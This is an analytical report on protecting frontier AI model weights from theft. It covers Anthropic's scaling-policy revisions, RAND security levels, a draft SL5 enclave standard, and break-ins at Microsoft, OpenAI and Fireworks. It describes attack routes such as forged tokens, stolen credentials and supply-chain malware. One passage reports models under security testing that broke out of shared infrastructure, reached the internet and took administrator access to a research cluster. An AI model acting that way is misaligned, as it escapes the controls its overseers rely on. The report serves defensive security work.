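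Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely than theft by an employee, since thousands of people can look for jailbreaks and few can access the weights. But the company aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks of finding it, whereas a stolen copy works indefinitely. If the employee publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a model without safeguards, which is the situation the threshold concerns.

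Excluding state programs runs into the same problem. In the invented example of the model that helps amateurs, suppose that half of the copies a state agency steals later reach a criminal gang. Each theft by the agency now does 55 units of harm on average instead of 5. The sum of the two attackers' harms rises from 24 to 64 at SL2 and from 8.5 to 43.5 at SL3, so moving from SL2 to SL3 now removes only about a third of the harm instead of two-thirds. A company can safely ignore an attacker who gains little from a model only if it expects him not to pass the model on.

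The excluded employees are also the people whose accounts an outside attacker would most want. ASL-3 protects these accounts by requiring two-party approval, so an attacker who takes over one account still needs a second person's consent. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard would stop an employee with legitimate access from stealing the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover such an employee, so a company that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3.

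### From one model to the pace of research

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance center, Anthropic's first policy required it to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic no longer commits to adopting the industry-wide safeguards on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

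In 2025 the company was ready to drop its ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Since the Version 3.0 rewrite, it has promised to "maintain or improve" them over time, though the details may change. It also stopped writing lists of controls for future levels because it had found them too rigid.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on July 8, 2026:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) made clear that the threshold for automated AI research is about the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and that the company may pause in circumstances where the policy doesn't require it.
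- Version 3.2 (April 29) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports.
- Version 3.3 (May 26) redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It now concerns systems that can take the place of the few experts able to develop such weapons.
- Version 3.4 (July 8) revised the research threshold again and cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

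None of these revisions changed the level of security against theft that Anthropic wants. For models that can replace scarce weapons experts, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and recommends that the industry aim for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, depending on which attackers are plausible. For automated AI research, it also recommends SL4 and adds that no insider, including the chief executive, should be able to use a model for catastrophic harm. Which insiders it wants to guard against therefore depends on what the models can do.

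The research threshold has moved furthest from the idea of a level for each model. In Version 3.0, a single model could cross it if the company determined that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In Version 3.4, the threshold can be crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81, not 18.

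*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it had met this threshold in a share prospectus filed on November 10, 2026. The company said that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but a company can't respond to the first by giving one model a higher security level, because the models that would justify it don't exist yet. Anthropic's measures for this threshold cover the whole company. They include central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for intruders and for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems, and research into new kinds of security.

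Matching security to a model also requires a company to know what the model can do, and this has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out the earlier research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also said its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

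Outside reviewers with access to confidential data can be uncertain too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold by July 15, before the company thought so. Zinner notes that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A per-model system can deal with such doubt by treating uncertain cases as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The more models are treated this way, the less the system differs from one high security level for all of them.

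Safeguards that limit how people use a model are still easier to set one model at a time. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The main purpose of these measures was to prevent customers from misusing the models and the models from taking unauthorized actions, though limiting staff use may also make theft somewhat harder because fewer people and machines handle the model.

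### Laws aimed at developers

Governments have started to write parts of these voluntary policies into law. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require developers of frontier AI to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The duty falls on the company, and one framework can cover several models, but this doesn't settle whether the company must give them all the same security.

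Anthropic handles its legal duties separately from its own policy, using compliance documents to address the specific thresholds by which SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. For future regulation, it recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must make the case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. It suggests that a developer could submit one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

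## The case for a separately secured zone inside the organization

The imaginary company could build separate systems for the frontier run instead of raising its shared ones to SL3. If those systems also have their own logins and a guarded boundary, they form an enclave. Inside it, the company can enforce rules that the speech team would find too restrictive, while that team keeps working outside as before.

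The best argument for an enclave is that the company can design it on the assumption that an attacker already controls everything else. The security team cuts nearly all of the control relationships and defends the few connections that remain, instead of having to find and secure thousands. This also makes the system simpler, and Thiergart argues that developers trying to reach SL5 need to look for every way to make their systems radically less complex.

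Governments already protect their secrets in separately secured zones. Under the security rules of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, a visitor who isn't on a Top Secret area's access list must be escorted and recorded in the visitor log, which isn't required of a clerk in an ordinary office. Defense contractors and payment firms have set similar boundaries around data on their own computers. Their rules are more useful to an AI company because they address what counts as inside the zone.

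### How contractors and payment firms draw the line

US government contractors hold a lot of unclassified information that the law still requires them to protect. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-171; Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out NIST's requirements for doing so. These apply only to the parts of a contractor's systems that process, store or transmit the information, or that protect those parts. A contractor can therefore limit how much it has to secure by isolating those parts in a separate security domain, using firewalls, separate hardware or both. Ross and Pillitteri say this can protect the information adequately without raising the whole organization's security beyond what its own work requires.

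A contractor can narrow what the requirements cover by isolating a domain. This is close to a direct argument against securing the whole organization, but the requirements also cover systems that protect the domain. If the domain accepts ordinary company logins, for example, the requirements cover the login system too.

The payment industry has worked this out in more detail. Firms that handle card numbers must follow a standard called PCI DSS, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises them to assume that every system is in scope until they have verified otherwise. It sorts systems like this:

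| Category | What belongs in it | Does the standard apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected zone | Systems that store, process or transmit card data, and anything on the same network segment | Yes |
| Connected or security-affecting | Systems that can reach the zone, even by way of another system, or that supply it with logins, software patches, time signals, log storage or firewalls | Yes |
| Out of scope | Systems that do none of this and can't get into the zone through a system that does | No |

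The middle row is Microsoft's clean source principle turned into a compliance rule. A system falls out of scope only if an attacker with full administrative control of it still couldn't affect the security of the zone. *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, published by the accounting firm Crowe, shows that the categories remain in the current version of the standard. That version refers throughout to affecting the security of the card data instead of the security of the zone, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. An AI company would do well to copy the new wording, because it also covers a checkpoint left on a laptop outside the zone.

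The 2017 guidance includes a worked example that fits the imaginary company well. A firm has an ordinary office network, a protected zone, and a third network between them for services that both need, such as logins, backups and patching. The firm applies the full standard to these shared services. It blocks all traffic that starts in the office network and heads for the zone, and it gives office staff's accounts no access to the zone. Administrators can manage the shared services only from inside the middle network. The Council treats the office network much as it would treat an administrator's home network. If an administrator has to work from a desk in the office network, that workstation comes into scope, and the administrator must go through a single hardened machine, using a different account for each step.

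So the company could keep one login system for all four of its projects, as long as it brings that system up to the frontier run's level and makes sure the speech team's accounts give no path to the weights. This is cheaper than building everything twice. But the Council says its examples don't cover an attacker who takes over an administrator's account in the office network and uses it to enter the zone, which is how the imaginary thief got in. To prevent that, it recommends limiting each administrator's account to the part of the network that person administers.

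The Council calls segmentation "not a silver bullet" and says attackers commonly begin with systems that a firm considers out of scope, then work their way toward the card data. Firms must have testers try to break through the boundary at least once a year, or every six months if they provide services to other firms.

Card numbers are also much easier to isolate than weights. Most of a retailer's staff never need to see one, and a firm can replace the numbers in its records with meaningless stand-ins. AI researchers work on the model itself all day, so an enclave for weights must include most of them or give them a way to work on a model without handling its files.

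### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed attempt to do this comes from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart leads. The group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and the latest edition on June 4. The standard contains 43 controls, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security measures. Around 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, government and data center firms worked on the technical side. The acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft deliberately covers only what companies have to plan years ahead. For much of the rest, the group's *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the standard that the US Department of Defense sets for cloud companies handling its secret information.

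The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer boundary surrounds what the Task Force calls the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Model development, training and the company's own use of its models all take place there. The network can span several sites, but two encryption devices from different suppliers must protect each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

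According to the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, any system with network access to the protected information must sit in a "Red Zone", a space built to selected US intelligence agency rules for secret facilities. The zone has no windows unless the safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and shielding to keep radio signals in. The March edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also required interlocking double doors at every entrance and at least two authorized people present at all times.

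In the SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components*, the inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves and is meant to separate researchers from the files. An enclave holds "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold the company has set, along with every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen inside. Lower-risk models stay outside the enclaves, so the zone still relies on a rule applied to each model, and a company that sets its threshold too high will leave dangerous models in the outer area.

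Three sets of rules govern what crosses into and out of an enclave.

- **Code.** Nothing runs in an enclave unless the company has approved it, tested it and signed it cryptographically. Researchers can't type commands and experiment there. They do that in the outer network, where code can run without full human review.
- **Outgoing data.** Hardware on the enclave's boundary caps the outbound flow, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need. To save capacity, a company could discard the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or have the model send out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out.
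- **Location.** Each enclave must fit in one facility. A company can have several, but it can't connect them directly by network, and it must move anything above the outbound cap on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the location rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest a speculative workaround in which sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

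Suppose a researcher in the imaginary company wants to try a new way of training the frontier model. She leaves her phone outside, passes through the double doors and sits at a wired machine. She writes her code in the outer network and tries it on a small model. When it works, she submits it for testing and signing, and the enclave's chips check the signature before running the code on the frontier model. Measurements come back to her through the capped link. If she needs a dataset from the internet, it waits in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for content that might corrupt a model. She never opens a weight file, and a thief who took over her account would also find it hard to open one.

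The company also assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff at the bottom to custodians of the weights at the top, and rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Operations on the weights require two people, one of them a custodian. The company keeps an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, passes its security requirements down to subcontractors, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

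### Dependencies that remain

Most of the imaginary company's shared dependencies disappear under this design, at least between the frontier run and the three ordinary projects.

| Shared by all four projects today | Under the Task Force's design |
| --- | --- |
| Chips, scheduler and storage | Separate for covered models |
| Logins and administrator accounts | Separate in practice, since no outside system can connect |
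| Staff laptops | Wired machines in Red Zones do the protected work |
| Code and data from outside | Still come in, after screening |
| Hardware suppliers | Largely the same firms, under closer checks |
| Staff | Can be the same people, with vetting and two-person rules |
| Security, legal and personnel departments | The same departments |
| Power and cooling | Undecided |

The first three rows cover the imaginary thief's route, and the administrator's credentials he stole no longer open anything that matters.

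An air gap doesn't protect against corrupted content that the company brings in itself. Models need enormous amounts of outside data, and the software that trains them includes a great deal of outside code. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defenses against corrupted content insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they require companies to invest in research on better ones. Their detailed rule calls for human review only of content that the screening software flags or can't decide on, and lets companies review just a sample of that. A poisoned dataset that the software judges clean can therefore enter the network without a person having looked at it. Code bound for an enclave gets a second check through testing and signing, so data is probably the easier way in.

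Vetting is the part of the draft that has changed most visibly. In March, Thiergart and colleagues relied on an industry scheme of background checks and said that companies might need government help to make it adequate. The June edition, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets companies choose between the industry scheme and a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff under its own authority. The Task Force says the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may require new law. The design depends on vetting staff at the highest levels, which the Task Force describes as an active area of research.

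The company's security team also works both inside and outside the enclave. The chief security officer or a site manager certifies that the company's own Red Zones meet the requirements, whereas a government body would do this for an intelligence agency. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves unresolved whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression. The program that watches for disloyal employees combines the company-wide security, legal and personnel departments. Some of their records, such as who holds the highest clearance or who is in trouble at work, would be useful to a spy even if the departments' computers can't reach the enclave.

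A zone therefore still needs a fairly secure company around it. An AI company could probably leave its spam filter at SL1, but it couldn't count on the air gap to make up for a personnel department at SL1.

### How much of the company moves inside

An enclave saves the most when few people and machines need to be in it, and the outer network in the Task Force's design could be very large.

| Work | Where the design puts it |
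| --- | --- |
| Training, fine-tuning or running a covered model, or studying its internals | Weight enclave |
| Writing and testing code for it | SL5 Network |
| Experiments that a covered model designs and runs itself | Confined machines in the SL5 Network |
| Staff use of a covered model | SL5 Network |
| Serving a model to the public | Outside the zone |

Denain and Wu estimate that a zone for final training runs alone might have held a tenth of OpenAI's research chips in 2024. But Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. Much of that comes from the experiments that used most of the remaining chips.

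The same thing happens with staff. Suppose the imaginary company employs 1,000 people. A zone around the frontier run needs the 30 named people and perhaps 20 administrators. If the zone also has to include 200 researchers whose experiments feed into the run and 150 engineers who use the finished model to write software, it grows to 400 people. Security staff can watch 50 people closely, but with 400 the company has put its research division under SL5 rules and left out sales, finance and the speech team, which is most of the way to securing the whole organization.

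The burden this would impose depends partly on who needs the top clearance. The March edition required a continuous escort in a Red Zone for anyone without it, which would be impractical for 350 people who work there every day. The June screening rule covers people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a far smaller group. If the Task Force applies the same limit to the rules for entering buildings, most researchers could work in the outer network with lighter vetting.

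The Task Force's draft at least accounts for where researchers want to live. Thiergart warned in 2025 that few engineers would move to a data center in the desert, and that the strict compartments usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Under the draft, a company can convert an office in San Francisco into a Red Zone and link it to a distant data center, so researchers work in windowless rooms but can stay in the city.

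The larger gap is that the SL5 Network can't serve the public. It has no publicly accessible components, so a company that sells access to a covered model must put a copy of the weights somewhere else, and a thief will target that copy instead. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. The draft is mainly intended for companies close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model's value to such a company to come increasingly from internal use. The company could keep its best model in the zone and sell access to a weaker one. A company whose best model is also its main product would benefit much less from the zone.

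### High-security clusters so far

The higher-security research environments that OpenAI required for Astra in August 2026 are the clearest example of a separately secured zone in use for a frontier model, though outsiders can't tell how close they come to SL5.

Others are also working toward this kind of security. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of open problems in the field, says Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure clusters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the task force expects to produce prototypes of cluster-scale security measures. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report on weights, proposes a national program to reach that level.

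Standards are at a similarly early stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that developers and data center operators either treat AI infrastructure like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. It recommended tailoring NIST's existing catalogue, as the Task Force has done. In August 2026 NIST released a first public draft of its own analysis of AI data center security. The draft identifies gaps and proposes basic recommendations, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

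### One enclave per run, or one for all of them

A company could build an enclave for a single frontier run or for all of its frontier runs. An enclave for one run is a per-run security tier with its shared dependencies removed. An enclave for all frontier runs is more like a small organization with a high security baseline. The runs inside share logins, administrators and tools, which is tolerable because the company protects all of those as well as it can.

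To compare the two, suppose the company has four frontier models and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into any one enclave.

| | Four separate enclaves | One shared enclave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of models stolen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all four | Under 0.001% | 5% |

If the four models are about equally capable, a thief who has one gains little from the other three, so the shared enclave is much safer. It is also cheaper, since the company builds and staffs one set of systems instead of four. The company could spend some of the savings on lowering the 5 percent risk.

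But more people and more code in one enclave mean more ways to break in. If only the newest model is worth stealing, it is safer alone once sharing raises the risk above 5 percent. If an attacker would settle for any of the four models, the shared enclave remains safer until its risk exceeds 18.5 percent.

These figures assume that the four enclaves are fully separate, but in practice they would probably share some systems. The Task Force allows several weight enclaves but puts them all in the same SL5 Network, where they could easily share a login system, a staging area and a code-signing process. Anyone who controlled that process could get a malicious program approved for every enclave. Four such enclaves would cost four times as much as one and might still all be compromised together.

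An enclave built for one training run also tends to be used for later ones. The next frontier run needs the previous model to generate training data, grade answers and write code, so the company must either move the old weights into a new enclave or start the new run in the old one. Most companies would reuse the building, chips and trained staff. The second run then inherits any accounts, software and access permissions left over from the first, along with any intruder still inside.

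## Can accounts, code and administration be kept apart? Evidence from break-ins

The case for securing the whole organization rests partly on how often an intruder who takes over a shared system gets from there to the weights, and nobody knows that figure. In the invented example, hardening the shared systems protected the run better only if this happened in more than five of every six takeovers. The closest thing to real data is a small set of published accounts of break-ins at technology companies. None of these intruders is reported to have set out to steal a frontier model, but they moved through accounts, staff devices, code repositories and administrators' permissions, all of which an AI company's training runs share with the rest of its work.

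### A test account that led to executives' email

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft's security team discovered that a group belonging to Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into its corporate email. According to Microsoft (2024), the group had entered in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old account in a test environment. It then read a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff, and copied some emails and documents. The group seems to have looked first for what Microsoft knew about it.

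Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how attackers got from a test account to executives' email. The test environment contained an old application with elevated access to the corporate environment. The attackers took over this application and used its permissions to give themselves access to mailboxes. The test account also lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Microsoft says its current rules would make this mandatory in any new test environment, but evidently nobody had applied them to the old one. The company promised to bring its old systems up to current standards immediately, even where this disrupted its business.

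Microsoft recommends the clean source principle, under which the test application should have been as secure as the mailboxes it could open. But a company that ranked its systems by importance would probably have put an old test environment near the bottom. The equivalent in an AI company might be a two-year-old trial cluster whose automated account can still read the checkpoint storage.

The evidence is less clear about which barriers held. In January Microsoft said it had so far found no evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the company later revised part of this, saying the group had reached source code repositories and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*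 (2024), an official US investigation of an earlier break-in, mentions the same three targets (email, source code and internal systems) but not AI systems. The barrier around the AI systems may have worked, or the group may never have tried to cross it.

### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

The break-in the Board investigated is the best documented of these cases. In May and June 2023, a group the Board links to the Chinese government read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

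When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, which other services accept instead of asking for the password again. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the other services check the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make tokens in other people's names. The group had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016.

Microsoft ran two login systems, one for consumers and one for businesses and governments, each with its own keys. The stolen key came from the consumer system, so it should have worked only for consumer email. But customers had asked for a single service that listed the valid keys of both systems, and Microsoft built one without adequately updating the software that checks login tokens. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open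 essentially any account in Microsoft's hosted email service.

This case is a problem for the enclave approach, because Microsoft had given its more sensitive customers a separate login system, much as an AI company might do for its frontier run. The separation failed because of a convenience Microsoft added later. An AI company could make the same mistake by building one dashboard to manage accounts inside and outside its enclave. The payment industry requires firms to test their boundaries at least once a year, but a mistake made soon after a test could go unnoticed for most of a year.

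The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed doing so. Later that year, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to its manual replacement process. The business system replaced its keys automatically, but the consumer system had no alarm to warn the responsible teams that a key was getting old. The neglected consumer system endangered the better-maintained business system, as advocates of securing the whole organization would predict.

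As of March 2024, Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had most probably been in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the post only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

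Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier intrusion by the same group, though it has no specific evidence for one. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile networking company, and it believes the group had already taken over an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group used the device to enter Microsoft's network under the engineer's name. The group searched for information about login systems between April and August 2021 and, Microsoft believes, found sensitive data about them.

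An acquisition of this kind adds people, devices and accounts to a company all at once. A per-run tier would bar a new engineer from working on the frontier run, but it wouldn't keep an infected device off the network that the run's administrators use.

Intruders this skilled seem to look for shared login systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. Those attackers wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers had written it, and how companies stored their keys.

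It is also unclear whether any barrier limited the damage in 2023. Microsoft is confident that the group used the key only on email, but the key could also have opened other cloud applications. Microsoft believes that the group limited its use of the key to avoid detection. When the company cancelled the key, the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins). This fits Microsoft's advice to expect attackers to switch to the easiest remaining path.

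### A forum outside the systems where models are built

Most of the evidence that separation can work comes from OpenAI. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, whose article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

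If the account is right, an intruder took over a system used across the company but could not reach the weights. This resembles the row of the earlier table where taking over a shared system never gives access to the weights, and a company does best by hardening the training run itself.

But this hacker may have been a weak test of OpenAI's security. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If so, the attack was probably OC2 at most on RAND's scale. Neither The Star's report nor *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) explains how the hacker got in, whether the hacker tried to go further, or what stood in the way. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing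 its secrets. OpenAI has since said that it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

The forum also held information worth stealing. Employees who work on protected models talk to colleagues who don't, on systems the whole company uses, so isolating the weights doesn't stop the ideas behind them from leaking.

### Malware in shared software

Attackers can also get in through code that a company didn't write. In May 2026 attackers planted malware in TanStack, a common open-source library, as part of a campaign against many companies. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers gained access to a few internal code repositories that these employees could open, and stole a limited set of credentials from those repositories. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that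 the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or its intellectual property, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

The damage seems to have been limited to what the two employees had permission to access. If every engineer had been able to open every repository, the same malware on the same two devices would have exposed all the repositories. Limiting permissions takes little effort, and it worked here without an enclave or a special security tier for any training run.

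The repositories did contain signing certificates, which prove to a phone or computer that an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no fake software signed with them, but it replaced them and had Mac users update their apps by June 12. Signing also matters in the SL5 Task Force's design, in which an enclave runs only code the company has signed. OpenAI's certificates were for consumer apps, and nothing suggests they would have admitted code to a training cluster. But if a company kept its enclave's signing keys in a repository that ordinary staff devices could open, malware on one of those devices might be enough to get hostile code approved.

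A month earlier, in April, OpenAI had urged Mac users to update their apps after a similar attack on shared software, though the attackers had not breached its systems or user data, according to OECD's *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026). OpenAI then sped up new protections, including a setting that makes devices wait before installing newly released software. That setting would have blocked the malware in May, but OpenAI was introducing it in phases and the two devices hadn't received it yet.

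A security baseline that covers nearly every device can still leave a good deal of risk. Suppose that a company has updated 4,900 of its 5,000 devices, and that each of the other 100 has a 1 percent chance of installing an infected package before anyone notices. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With ten devices left, it is still almost 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why securing a whole organization takes a long time.

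A company's own AI can also breach shared infrastructure. In the July 2026 incident that led OpenAI to shut down its container service, models undergoing security tests exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI responded by isolating workloads more strictly and further restricting access to weights.

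### A supplier that held its customers' keys

Of these cases, the breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, came closest to a theft of weights. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials to access secrets that customers had stored with it, such as the keys to their other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

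Five weeks later, Fireworks reported that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights.

"Incomplete" could mean a checkpoint from late in a training run, which a thief could use almost as well as the finished model, or a file that holds a third of a model's weights, which would be nearly useless. Nothing in these reports suggests that the models belonged to a frontier developer, and the reports describe the weights as affected or reached, not as copied.

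A second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the next day the intruders used that company to get onto the machines and run their own job, which affected more customer data. The imaginary thief did much the same on the 20,000-chip cluster, though he started inside the company.

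Three of Fireworks' customers have traced their own incidents to it. Uber says an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that its alarms never went off. Notion says the exposed data included conversations with its AI.

The chain of events was longest at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' activity. Nobody had removed the credentials in those records, and they led to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three cases. Even so, Cursor's account shows a dependency chain of several steps across two companies, and an inventory of Cursor's own systems would have missed the start of it.

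The Task Force's design would rule out most of these links for a protected model, since nothing outside can connect to the SL5 Network. A developer that serves its best model to the public from rented machines can't avoid them so easily. If the supplier's administrators can reach the machines that hold the weights, the weights' security also depends on the supplier's login system, whatever security level the developer has reached in its own offices.

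### Permissions did most of the damage

| Break-in | Way in | Shared dependency | What the intruders reached | What held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, disclosed January 2024 | Old test account | Test application with rights in the corporate environment | Leaders' email; later, source code and internal systems | No reported access to AI systems |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown, perhaps an acquired firm's device in 2021 | Consumer signing key that business email also accepted | Email at 22 organizations | No known barrier; the group seems to have limited itself |
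| OpenAI, early 2023 | Not reported | Company-wide messaging | Details of AI designs | Systems where OpenAI builds its models |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Malware in an open-source library | Two employees' devices and their access to code | Some code repositories and a few credentials | No evidence of access to production systems |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Internal credentials, then a cloud supplier | Credentials that opened many customers' accounts | Customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Payment card numbers, which Fireworks did not store |

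In four of the five cases, the intruders advanced using logins, keys or permissions that the systems accepted as genuine. In the fifth, it is unknown how the hacker moved around in OpenAI's messaging systems. Hardening the target doesn't help much against someone who has valid permission to open it. This supports Microsoft's advice to secure identity systems before anything else. It is also the strongest evidence in these cases for the view that a company must protect shared systems as strongly as its most valuable training run.

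The 2023 forgery also shows how a strict rule for one training run can fail. Two-party approval stops an attacker who has stolen one employee's login, but an attacker who can forge tokens can pose as both people. The rule works against forgery only if the storage system checks something independent of the company's login system, such as a physical security key held by each person. Anthropic requires physical keys for access to weights, but they add little protection against forgery if the login system checks the key and the storage system relies on the token it then issues.

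The cases give less support to the idea that everything in the company must be equally secure. At OpenAI, narrow permissions seem to have contained malware on two ordinary devices in 2026, and a hacker who was reading the staff forum in 2023 apparently could not reach the systems for building models. Those attackers were a malware campaign aimed at many companies and a lone hacker. In the two Microsoft cases, state intelligence services got past the separation they met. Five cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits RAND's scale, on which a barrier that defeats OC2 attackers may do nothing against OC4 attackers.

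### The break-ins nobody knows about

The public learned of the OpenAI forum case only because two people talked to a newspaper more than a year later. The company had told its employees and board, but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. It did not tell law enforcement, because its executives didn't think a foreign government was involved. Other companies have presumably kept quiet about break-ins too.

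Some victims never learn of a break-in. The State Department discovered the forged tokens in 2023 because it had paid for a premium license with extra logs and had written its own alert to search them. Few if any of the other victims had those logs. The group also opened the Commerce Secretary's mailbox, and the Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft. Microsoft first dated the theft at Commerce to June 21, but logs later showed that the group had been in since June 6.

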